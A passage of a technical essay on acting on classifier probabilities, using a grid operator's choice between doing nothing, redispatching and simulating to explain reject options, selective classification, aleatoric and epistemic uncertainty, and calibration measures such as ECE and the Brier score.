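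The underlying weakness, as Simeone points out, is that value-at-risk limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. He suggests the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average result over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. At $p = 0.03$, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 3% in which the grid is insecure and another 2% in which it is secure. Doing nothing costs 600 on average over these outcomes, redispatching 10 and the simulation 8, so the simulation is again the best choice. But the operator can't calculate these averages from the set alone, because they depend on $p$.

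A method can also meet a guarantee that holds only on average while missing every insecure state. If 1% of grid states are insecure, a prediction set that always contains only "secure" includes the truth 99% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to guarantees that hold within groups of cases chosen in advance. A utility could require such a guarantee for heat waves, for example, when a larger share of states may be insecure.

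### When to decline to answer

Running the simulation is a form of deferral, since the classifier's answer no longer determines the decision. The theory of deferral began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied characters blurred by worn print or noisy devices. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

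In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of $c$. If the most probable class has probability $q$, answering has an expected loss of $1-q$, so the system should reject the case when $1-q$ is at least $c$. With two classes and $c = 0.2$, it answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects the case otherwise. The loss from rejection can differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). It might be higher for the grid at night, when few engineers are on duty.

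Unequal error costs shift this range. The simulation costs 2, a fifth of the cost of an unnecessary redispatch, so the upper threshold for the grid is also 0.8. But the lower threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.002 because missing a danger costs far more. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives a version of the rule that covers such cases: reject when the expected cost of the best available answer exceeds the cost of rejecting.

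Often nobody can put a number on how bad a rejection is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) mentions this difficulty for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Its method instead lets the user choose a tolerable error rate. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

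To find the threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv sorted about 5,000 photographs with known classes by the network's confidence. They then tried out thresholds in a binary search, calculating for each an upper limit on the true error rate, and looked for the one that kept the most cases within the target. The limits held with a probability of 99.9%, provided new photographs came from the same source. On a further 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, they got these results:

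| Target error rate | Share of cases answered | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to answer every case. Declining roughly a fifth of the photographs thus removed most of the errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. An ideal version of this network could answer 93.5% of cases without a mistake. When the real network answered 93.2% of cases, it got 3.8% of those wrong.

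Setting a target error rate implies costs, even if nobody states them. Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed cost of rejection, a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy: order the cases by expected cost and reject those beyond some cutoff. Choosing a target therefore also sets a cutoff and an implied cost of rejection, which may be wrong for the application. An error rate of 1% is impressive for photographs, but if 1% of the grid states that an operator leaves alone are insecure, leaving a state alone costs her 10 on average, the same as redispatching.

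### The objection that a well-placed label is enough

Even with these thresholds, the operator doesn't need to see a probability if the only actions are doing nothing and redispatching, and their costs never change. The operator only needs to know whether $p$ is above 0.01, so the builders can move the cutoff for the label "insecure" from 0.5 to 0.01. An operator who redispatches only when the label is "insecure" will then always make the same choice as one who sees the probability.

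Several sources support this objection. Elkan himself says that when costs are fixed, the end of each branch in a decision tree, a classifier made of successive yes-or-no questions, can be labeled with the best decision. The software library scikit-learn includes a tool that tunes the cutoff for constant costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule. If a rejection costs 0.2, any probability above 0.8 leads to the same answer, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

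Even calibration can seem unnecessary. Geifman and El-Yaniv needed confidence scores only to rank the cases, not to be true probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual corrections, such as temperature scaling, do little for selective classification because they rescale the scores but rarely change their order. Builders can try many cutoffs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest loss without checking whether a score of 0.03 corresponds to a 3% probability.

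The objection is largely right for a local controller that can only open or close a breaker, when the costs are fixed in advance. But the builders still have to check scores against outcomes to find the score at which the true probability crosses 0.01. An appendix to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that a score calibrated only at the threshold is good enough for this purpose, even if it is very unreliable elsewhere. Such a score may take only two values, one above the threshold and one below, each with a known error rate. The tuned label is then a calibrated forecast, but a very coarse one that fits only one set of costs.

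Costs in a control room change. Suppose redispatching costs 50 on a hot afternoon because the spare generators are expensive to run. Without a simulation, the threshold rises to 50/1000, or 0.05. At $p = 0.03$ the old label is still "insecure", and an operator who follows it spends 50 to avoid an expected loss of 30. If she has the probability, she can apply the new threshold at once. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) counts this among the main benefits of calibration. A score that only ranks the cases is not enough, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes, because the formula gives the threshold as a probability. With such a score, the builders would have to retune the cutoff on past outcomes every time the price changed.

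In some businesses the costs of an error differ with every case, so no single probability cutoff works for all of them. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 by annoying the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

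A label is also hard to combine with other evidence. Suppose two states have $p = 0.005$ and $p = 0.0005$, so the tuned cutoff labels both "secure". A repair crew then reports a fault that the classifier's measurements don't reflect. This kind of fault is five times as common when the grid is insecure, so by Bayes' rule the operator multiplies the odds of "insecure" by five, which gives a probability of about 0.025 for the first state and 0.0025 for the second. If she has no time for a simulation, she should now redispatch in the first state and do nothing in the second. With only the label, she could update only the average probability for all "secure" states and would have to treat the two alike.

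The same calculation helps when danger becomes more common overall. Elkan derived a formula that converts a probability $p$, correct where a share $b$ of cases is positive, into the probability $p'$ that is correct where the share is $b'$:

$$p' = \frac{b'(p - pb)}{b - pb + b'p - bb'}$$

If 2% of grid states are normally insecure but 10% are during a heat wave, an estimated 0.005 probability that a state is insecure rises to about 0.027, well past the threshold of 0.01. The formula assumes that the heat wave changes only the proportions of secure and insecure states, not what each kind looks like. This assumption fails if the heat wave also brings unfamiliar patterns of power flow.

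The tuned label also fails when a third action, simulation, is available. States with $p = 0.03$ and $p = 0.9$ are both "insecure" under the cutoff of 0.01, but the operator should simulate the first and redispatch in the second. At $p = 0.005$ the label is "secure", although a simulation would cost 2.05 on average and doing nothing costs 5. The builders could add a third label, "simulate", for probabilities between 0.002 and 0.8, which would again match the best choice every time if costs were fixed. But when the engineer is busy and no simulation is possible, the operator needs the single cutoff of 0.01, and when redispatching costs 50, the range for simulation becomes 0.0021 to 0.96. The builders would have to anticipate every combination of costs and available actions and supply a set of labels for each, whereas $p$ is the same in all of them.

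## Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing knowledge

So far we have assumed that the grid operator knows the true probability $p$ that the grid is insecure. A real operator has only a trained model's estimate. An estimate of 3% may mean that 3 in 100 states with these measurements are insecure and that even the best possible model couldn't identify which ones. Or it may mean that the model was trained on few states like this one, and 3% is a compromise between the possibility that the true probability is near zero and the possibility that it is several times higher than 3%. According to the second premise, the right action depends on both the estimate and which of these explanations is correct.

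### Two words and their history

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces *aleatoric*, the term for uncertainty from chance, to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and *epistemic*, the term for uncertainty from missing knowledge, to the Greek *episteme*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. She could look up the word in a dictionary, but she can do nothing to reduce her uncertainty about the coin.

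ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* traces the terms "aleatoric" (from chance) and "epistemic" (from missing knowledge) to 17th-century philosophical writings. Engineers later made the distinction part of formal risk studies. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which drew up a method for estimating earthquake hazard, told analysts to treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately and to show users all of the epistemic uncertainty. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an analyst who followed this advice would spend much, if not most, of the effort of a hazard study on handling uncertainty.

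According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025), the terms "aleatoric" (from chance) and "epistemic" (from missing knowledge) were rare in machine learning until Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall used them in work on neural networks in 2016 and 2017. Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can eliminate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) calls this the field's most-cited definition.

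The usual definitions thus combine two ideas, where the uncertainty comes from and whether more information can reduce it. Both ideas give the same classification for the coin and for the dictionary, but most of the disputes concern cases where the two classifications differ.

### Splitting the uncertainty of five models

The standard way to put numbers on the two kinds uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For two classes, the entropy in bits is

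$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5. Suppose that $M$ models give the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_M$ for "insecure", with an average of $\bar p$. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a decomposition by Depeweg and colleagues, which for such an ensemble becomes

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

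If someone told the operator which model is right, she would still face the entropy of that model's prediction. Since she doesn't know which model is right, she averages that entropy over all the models, and this average is the aleatoric term. The rest of the total, $I$, is the uncertainty that learning the right model would remove on average. It is called the mutual information between the model and the class. It is zero when all the models agree and grows as their predictions move apart.

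Two grid states each have five equally plausible models. In the agreed state, every model gives 0.03. In the disputed state, four models give 0.001 and the fifth gives 0.146, so the average is also 0.03.

| | Agreed state | Disputed state |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "insecure" | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.194 bits | 0.194 bits |
| Average entropy of the models | 0.194 bits | 0.129 bits |
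| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.065 bits |

The total entropy is $H(0.03) = 0.194$ bits in both states. In the disputed state, the four models that agree each have an entropy of 0.011 bits and the fifth has 0.600, so the average is 0.129. The remaining 0.065 bits, about a third of the total, come from disagreement between the models. An operator who sees only "3%" can't tell the two states apart.

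The 0.129 bits for the disputed state are an average over the five models, not a measurement of how much chance there is in that state. Chance accounts for 0.011 bits if the four models are right and 0.600 bits if the fifth is right. Someone who doesn't know which model is right therefore doesn't know the amount of aleatoric uncertainty either.

### What each kind calls for

If the models are right about the agreed state, more records of the same kind would only confirm the 3%. The operator can redispatch to give the grid more margin, and in the longer term the utility can install a sensor that gives the models a new input, such as the temperature of a line. In the disputed state, the operator can run a simulation or look for records of similar states to find out which model is right, and act cautiously until she knows.

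The cost table assumes that the simulation is always right, so the simulation resolves the uncertainty equally well whether the 3% comes from chance or from missing knowledge. The expected cost is 2.3 in both cases.

Real simulations use measurements, which contain errors. Suppose the 3% in the agreed state comes from a noisy sensor, and the flow on one line is so close to its limit that the reading can't show whether it is over. A simulation that uses the same reading can only return 3% again. It would cost the operator 2, and she would then redispatch anyway at a cost of 10, so she should redispatch at once. Suppose also that in the disputed state the readings are clear, and the models disagree only about what follows from them. The simulation calculates that, so running it is again the best choice, with an expected cost of 2.3. Both states have the same $p$ and cost table, but the best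 action differs.

Most real cases contain both kinds of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) make this point about engineering in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. Wind loads on a building are an example. The wind varies by chance, and engineers have incomplete knowledge of that variation because they estimate its long-term statistics from historical records. Li and colleagues note that more records improve the estimates. The wind still varies however many records there are, so the building needs a margin for that variation.

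### Choosing now and choosing later

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when an agent has to decide immediately. Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, often use this argument against separating the two kinds. The grid example supports the argument. If the operator has no time for a simulation, doing nothing costs 30 on average in either state and redispatching costs 10. The calculation uses only the average probability, so the disagreement among the models doesn't affect the decision.

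But Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that people can often refuse a decision, delay it, or first do something to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose the operator still can't run a simulation but can wait a few minutes while a colleague searches the logs for evidence of which model is right. In the agreed state the search is worthless, since every model gives 0.03 and she will redispatch whatever the colleague finds. In the disputed state there are two possible results:

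- With probability 0.8, one of the four models that agree is right. Then $p$ is 0.001, and she does nothing at an expected cost of 1.
- With probability 0.2, the fifth model is right. Then $p$ is 0.146, and she redispatches at a cost of 10.

In the disputed state, the search lowers her expected cost from 10 to $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 10 = 2.8$, so she should pay up to 7.2 for it. She should pay nothing for it in the agreed state. This assumes that no component fails while she waits. If a perfect simulation is also available, the search lowers her expected cost only from 2.3 to about 1.5. The source of uncertainty matters most when other ways of finding out are slow or expensive.

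Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make a similar case for large language models. They say that most research on the uncertainty of these models uses it only to accept or reject an answer, and they would rather have the model reduce the uncertainty. For example, a request to "write a post announcing a new post-doc position" leaves the length, tone and audience open. A system that detects only high uncertainty can refuse to write the post. If it can also identify the request as the source of the uncertainty, it can ask the user for these details.

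The source of uncertainty can affect even immediate decisions when there are many of them. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned structural engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that uncertainty from missing knowledge can make random events depend on each other. Suppose a utility meets 100 states like the agreed one, each with an independent 3% chance of being insecure. It should expect 3 insecure states, and the probability of 10 or more is below 0.1%.

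Now suppose there are 100 states like the disputed one, and the same model is right for all of them. The expected number of insecure states is still 3, but there is an 80% chance that almost none are insecure and a 20% chance that about 15 are. The probability of 10 or more rises to about 19%. If every emergency costs the same, the expected total cost doesn't change. But if the utility has enough spare generators and engineers for five emergencies and not for fifteen, it needs to know whether the 3% reflects chance or missing knowledge. This matters to the manager who decides how much reserve to hold, but not to the operator who decides about a single state.

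### Whether the split is in the world or in the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler doesn't foresee one. The same uncertainty can therefore be epistemic in one model and aleatory in another. Even a coin toss is a matter of chance only by convention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing.

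A new sensor on the grid can reduce the uncertainty that a model has to treat as chance. Suppose that 1,000 past states share the same readings and 30 of them were insecure. A model that receives only these readings has to treat the 3% risk as chance. The utility then adds the temperature of one line. The line was hot in 40 of the states, of which 29 were insecure, and cool in the other 960, of which one was insecure. The estimate for a new state is now about 73% if the line is hot and 0.1% if it is cool, so most of what looked like chance has disappeared.

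Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that extra inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a richer model needs more data. Here, the original estimate of 3% was based on 1,000 states and had a standard error of about half a percentage point, while the 73% estimate is based on 40 states and has a standard error of about 7 points.

Conversations are a harder case because the inputs keep changing. A chatbot that can ask follow-up questions may treat its uncertainty as epistemic while it keeps asking. Once it stops, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric until it finds another question to ask. ICLR Blogposts adapts this example from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels are a subjective choice. In their view, modelers use the labels to show others which uncertainties they intend to reduce, and the labels don't reflect a true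 division.

This does not undermine the second premise, which doesn't need the division to be the same for everyone. The operator on duty tonight has certain sensors, one simulator and one engineer, and whether these can reduce a given uncertainty is a question of fact. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty roughly this way, as uncertainty that the available experiments can reduce. A planner who can install a temperature sensor by next summer may rightly call the 3% epistemic, while the operator has to treat it as chance. The word "epistemic" alone is therefore of little use on the operator's screen, because she needs to know which of the steps open to her would help.

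A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) report on the analysis of safety margins cites a looser test, by which ambiguity about the labels is unimportant if it doesn't affect any conclusion relevant to a decision. By this test, the labels matter to an operator whose simulation uses a noisy sensor but not to one with a perfect simulation.

### Several quantities with two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that even within a single model, researchers attach the two names to different quantities. They find "aleatoric uncertainty" used for at least four:

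- the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited new data;
- the randomness of the process that generated the training data;
- the randomness of the data on which someone evaluates the model;
- the average entropy of the predictions that the model's possible parameter settings give, which for an ensemble is the first term of the decomposition.

Researchers similarly use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the drop in entropy that unlimited new data would bring, the spread of the model's parameters, or the mutual information. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

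Suppose an observer has no idea how a coin is weighted and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. She predicts heads with 50% probability, so her total uncertainty is 1 bit. The decomposition assigns 0.72 bits of this to chance and 0.28 to missing knowledge. The 0.72 is an average over all the coins she thinks possible, so it can be wrong for the actual coin. If the coin has heads on both sides, unlimited tosses would remove all her uncertainty, which means none of it is due to chance. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat both terms as estimates, which can be highly inaccurate when data are scarce.

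In tests on models simple enough for exact calculation, mutual information was a poor guide to how far uncertainty would eventually fall. It was a better guide to how much information the next observation would provide about the model's parameters. This may explain why researchers who use it to choose new training examples get good results, since they usually collect only a few examples at a time.

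Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite answers. ICLR Blogposts considers a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one in which the positive class is certain and one in which it is impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of them. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

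The two estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. According to ICLR Blogposts, Mucsányi and colleagues compared them across twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so an input that ranked high on one estimate nearly always ranked high on the other. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, which should be an epistemic task. These results don't show that the two kinds of uncertainty are the same, because unfamiliar inputs may also be noisy. But a utility that put both numbers on the operator's screen might be giving her much the same information twice. It would have to check in its own records whether the two estimates ever distinguish states that call for different actions.

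Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that the decision-maker can achieve with her present beliefs. If she has to state a probability for each class and her loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the true class, this measure equals entropy. If she has to guess a number and her loss is the squared error, it equals the variance. Two people who face different decisions should therefore measure uncertainty differently.

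For an operator who can only do nothing or redispatch, the lowest expected cost is $1000p$ or 10, whichever is smaller. At $p = 0.03$ it is 10 in both states. The reducible part is how much new information would lower this cost on average, which the search of the logs already showed to be 7.2 in the disputed state and 0 in the agreed one. In the disputed state, 72% of the uncertainty is therefore reducible when measured by the operator's costs, compared with only a third when measured by entropy. The share measured by cost is so high because learning which model is right would usually let her avoid a redispatch.

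This approach makes the vague part of the old definitions explicit, because anyone who says how much of an uncertainty is reducible has to specify the loss, the learning method and the way of gathering data. The answer is still hard to calculate. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend using the present model to simulate future observations and estimate what a limited amount of data would achieve. If all five grid models are wrong, the figure of 7.2 is wrong too, so they insist on checking a model against outcomes that don't come from the model itself.

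### Uncertainty that ordinary data cannot remove

Young proves the dependence on how data are gathered. The proof uses two kinds of situation, $X=0$ and $X=1$, and a hidden fact $J$, which a fair coin toss set to either 0 or 1 once at the start.

1. All the training data come from $X=0$, where every label is a new fair coin toss that has nothing to do with $J$.
2. At $X=1$, the label always equals $J$.
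3. Someone asks for the label at $X=1$.

The training data contain no information about $J$, so the best prediction remains 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, however many examples there are. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew $J$ would know the answer. The mutual information is therefore also 1 bit. A single observation at $X=1$ would remove this uncertainty, but more data from $X=0$ would not reduce it.

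The standard measure thus classifies this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition does not, because it requires that more training data make epistemic uncertainty vanish. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both. One could respond that epistemic uncertainty only has to be reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this gives up the original definition, because one then has to say which data. That leaves three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. Young's contribution is the proof, and Young doesn't claim to be the first to notice that the source of uncertainty and its reducibility are separate matters.

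The construction applies directly to the grid. Suppose one transmission line was in service on every day in the records. Let $X=0$ on normal days and $X=1$ on days without the line, and let $J$ be whether the rest of the grid is secure without it. If normal days look the same whatever the value of $J$, another ten years of them will give a classifier no information about losing the line. One simulation with the line switched off determines $J$. A system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by logging more normal operation would collect data indefinitely without reducing that uncertainty.

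Young also covers the case in which the unusual situation occurs, but rarely. If it makes up a share $\eta$ of the data, then $n$ examples remove almost none of the uncertainty unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. Suppose the line is out of service on 1 day in 1,000, at random, and one such day is enough to reveal $J$. The probability that a year of daily records contains no such day is $0.999^{365}$, or 69%, so on average 69% of the uncertainty remains. Ten years of records would reduce this to about 3%, but the utility could run the simulation immediately instead.

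More ordinary data can even increase the epistemic term. In one of Young's experiments, the model had to predict a value outside the range of its training data. Two hypotheses agreed within that range but differed beyond it. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information rose by about a quarter. The extra examples could not show which hypothesis was right, but they made each hypothesis's prediction more definite, so the predicted value depended more on which one was right.

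It is unclear how often real grids resemble the construction. The exact zero depends on normal days giving no information about the loss of the line. But an engineer who knows circuit laws can learn a good deal from normal days, because the flows reveal how strongly the remaining lines are connected. A classifier that has only past labels can't make that inference. The line's effect may also depend on demand, in which case the utility needs a simulation for each level of demand, not just one.

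Simulations can also be wrong, and Young's noisy version of the construction allows for this. If each observation at $X=1$ matches $J$ only 90% of the time, the epistemic part starts at 0.53 bits and falls below 0.01 bits after ten independent observations. But ten runs of one faulty simulator would repeat the same error, so to get independent observations the utility would need different tools or a real test with the line out of service.

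The usual checks on a model's probabilities would not reveal the problem either. In the construction, 50% is the correct probability given the data, and over many such grids, half would prove insecure without the line, so a model that reports 50% passes every test of calibration. Measuring disagreement among an ensemble's members might also fail to reveal the problem, since Young proves that training can make the members agree while the uncertainty remains.

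## What calibration guarantees and how it is tested

The argument's third premise is that engineers can estimate the probability of an error well enough for others to rely on the estimate. Nobody can check such an estimate on a single grid state, because the state turns out either secure or insecure whether the classifier gave "insecure" a probability of 3% or 30%. Engineers can only check estimates across many cases, and they usually check for calibration.

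### One class or all of them

With two classes the definition is short. If $\hat p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "insecure", it is calibrated when

$$P(\text{insecure} \mid \hat p = s) = s$$

for every value $s$ that it gives. With more classes, researchers use the word for three properties, which *Classifier Calibration* distinguishes:

- Top class: of all cases in which the most probable class has a probability of 0.8, 80% belong to that class.
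- Each class: of all cases in which a particular class has a probability of 0.2, 20% belong to it, whether or not another class ranks higher.
- Whole distribution: of all cases with the same full list of probabilities, say 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, 70% belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third.

Most published calibration errors, including those of Guo and colleagues, concern only the top class, so they can hide large errors in the confidence for particular labels. Suppose a grid classifier gives 1,000 labels with a confidence of 97%. It labels 900 cases "secure" and is right on 891, and it labels 100 "insecure" and is right on 79. In total 970 labels are right, so the classifier is calibrated for the top class, although "secure" is right 99% of the time and "insecure" only 79%. *Classifier Calibration* treats the three properties as equivalent when there are two classes,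 but in this two-class example only the top-class property holds. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a simple repair, requiring the confidence to be right for each label separately.

Calibration for each class can also hold by coincidence. In an example from *Classifier Calibration*, a classifier gives the first of three classes a probability of 0.4 in 20 cases, and 8 of them belong to that class, as calibration requires. In ten of these cases, the classifier gives the second class 0.6, and 5 of the ten belong to the first class. In the other ten, it gives the second and third classes 0.3 each, and 3 belong to the first class. Someone who sees all three probabilities can tell the two groups apart, and 0.4 is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

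Calibration for the whole distribution rules this out, but testing it takes far more data. If a classifier rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible lists of probabilities for two classes and 1,001 for five, and most of the 1,001 will have few test cases or none. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* calls this kind of calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes. The grid classifier avoids this problem because it has only two classes, so the probability of "insecure" determines the other. From here on, "calibrated" refers to that probability.

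### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A table is enough for a basic check of calibration. *Classifier Calibration* reprints one from 1920, in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their probability and counted how often it rained. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is 53% of the time. A *reliability diagram* plots such a table, with the average forecast in each group on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Most of Hallenbeck's were a little above it, so it rained more often than he forecast.

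The expected calibration error that Guo and colleagues used, or ECE, is the weighted average distance of these points from the diagonal. For $N$ cases in $M$ groups, called bins, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_m - \bar p_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ their average predicted probability and $\bar y_m$ the share that turned out positive. The following results for 10,000 grid states are invented.

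| Average predicted probability | States | Insecure | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap times share of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 180 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.0171 |
| 0.03 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0205, or about 2%. That is lower than the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues found for most of their networks.

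The ECE depends on how the states are divided into bins. If an engineer merges the last three rows, the classifier has predicted 129 insecure states among 1,000, and there were 127. The low estimates in one row cancel the high ones in the others, so the ECE falls to 0.0173 although the classifier is the same. Ten bins of equal width, a common choice, would be worse for this operator. The first bin, from 0 to 0.1, would contain 9,800 of the 10,000 states and both thresholds, 0.002 and 0.01, at which she changes from doing nothing to taking a precaution. Placing the bin edges at her thresholds would make more sense.

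Narrow bins have the opposite fault. In a group of 100 states whose true probability is exactly 3%, the observed frequency differs from 3% by an average of 1.3 percentage points through chance alone. The ECE counts every gap as an error, so with many small bins even a perfectly calibrated classifier looks miscalibrated. Simeone notes that no choice of bins can both average out this noise and keep enough detail to locate the miscalibration.

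The choice of bins affects the ECE more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence in answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ECE with 10 bins differed from the ECE with 20 by up to about 13% of its value. The model nearly always chose one of a few round numbers, such as 95 and 100, so a small change in the bin edges moved many answers to a different bin. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label the parts of an image, found that for most methods the ECE changed only slightly between 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The ECE is therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same data than as an absolute measure of trustworthiness.

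*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that no finite sample is enough to estimate the exact ECE, which uses no bins. Binned ECE is a weaker standard. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), engineers can estimate it without assumptions about the data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. The paper cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as many cases would allow only twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second classifier that learns to predict the outcome from the first one's probabilities. To get the average gap right, the second classifier only has to determine whether the true frequency is above or below each prediction.

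### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. For two classes it is the average squared distance between the prediction and the outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if state $i$ was insecure and 0 if it was secure. It is a *proper* score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. *Classifier Calibration* explains how to split it into two parts. The calibration loss is the average squared gap between predictions and observed frequencies. The refinement loss comes from giving the same probability to cases with different outcomes, and no adjustment of the probabilities can remove it.

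If every state in the table has exactly the average probability of its row, the Brier score is 0.0258, of which 0.0005 is calibration loss and 0.0253 is refinement loss. Perfect calibration would improve the score by only 2%, but judged by the costs, this classifier's calibration is still worth fixing.

### Acting on a calibrated probability

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives each of 1,000 grid states a 0.03 probability of being insecure. Then 30 of them are insecure. Running the simulation on all of them costs $970 \cdot 2 + 30 \cdot 12 = 2300$, or 2.3 per state, which is the expected cost the operator calculates from the 0.03. The average and expected costs also match for the other two actions.

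Simeone presents the general result, which comes from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). The proof follows the same steps:

1. Take all cases with the same predicted probability $q$. By calibration, a share $q$ of them is positive.
2. The average cost of any action over these cases is therefore the expected cost that someone would calculate from $q$.
3. So the action with the lowest calculated cost also has the lowest actual average cost over these cases.
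4. A policy that sees only $q$ can't distinguish between the cases, so it can't do better on them. The same holds for every other value of $q$, and hence for all cases together.

Gopalan and colleagues call the two halves of this guarantee "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the operator's average loss matches what she expected, and "no regrets" means that she could not have lowered it by reading the probabilities differently. Both hold for any loss function, so the builders don't need to know hers.

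The guarantee covers only policies that depend solely on the prediction. An operator who also hears from a repair crew may be able to do better. The guarantee also concerns averages, and *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* warns against applying it to individual decisions.

### What miscalibration costs

In the first row of the table, the classifier gives a probability of 0.001, but the real frequency is 0.02. The operator does nothing and expects a cost of 1 per state. The actual cost is 20 per state, while the simulation would have cost 2.2. Over the 9,000 states, doing nothing costs 180,000, compared with 19,800 for the simulation.

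The gaps in the other rows add nothing to her expected cost. She simulates at 0.03 and 0.40 and redispatches at 0.90, and these are still the best actions at the true frequencies of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.84. The gap of 0.10 in the third row is about five times as large as the gap in the first, but both values are well inside the range where she simulates. Overestimating the risk also tends to add little expected cost. If the classifier gave 0.003 to states with a true frequency of 0.001, she would run unnecessary simulations at an expected cost of 2.01 per state instead of accepting an expected cost of 1.

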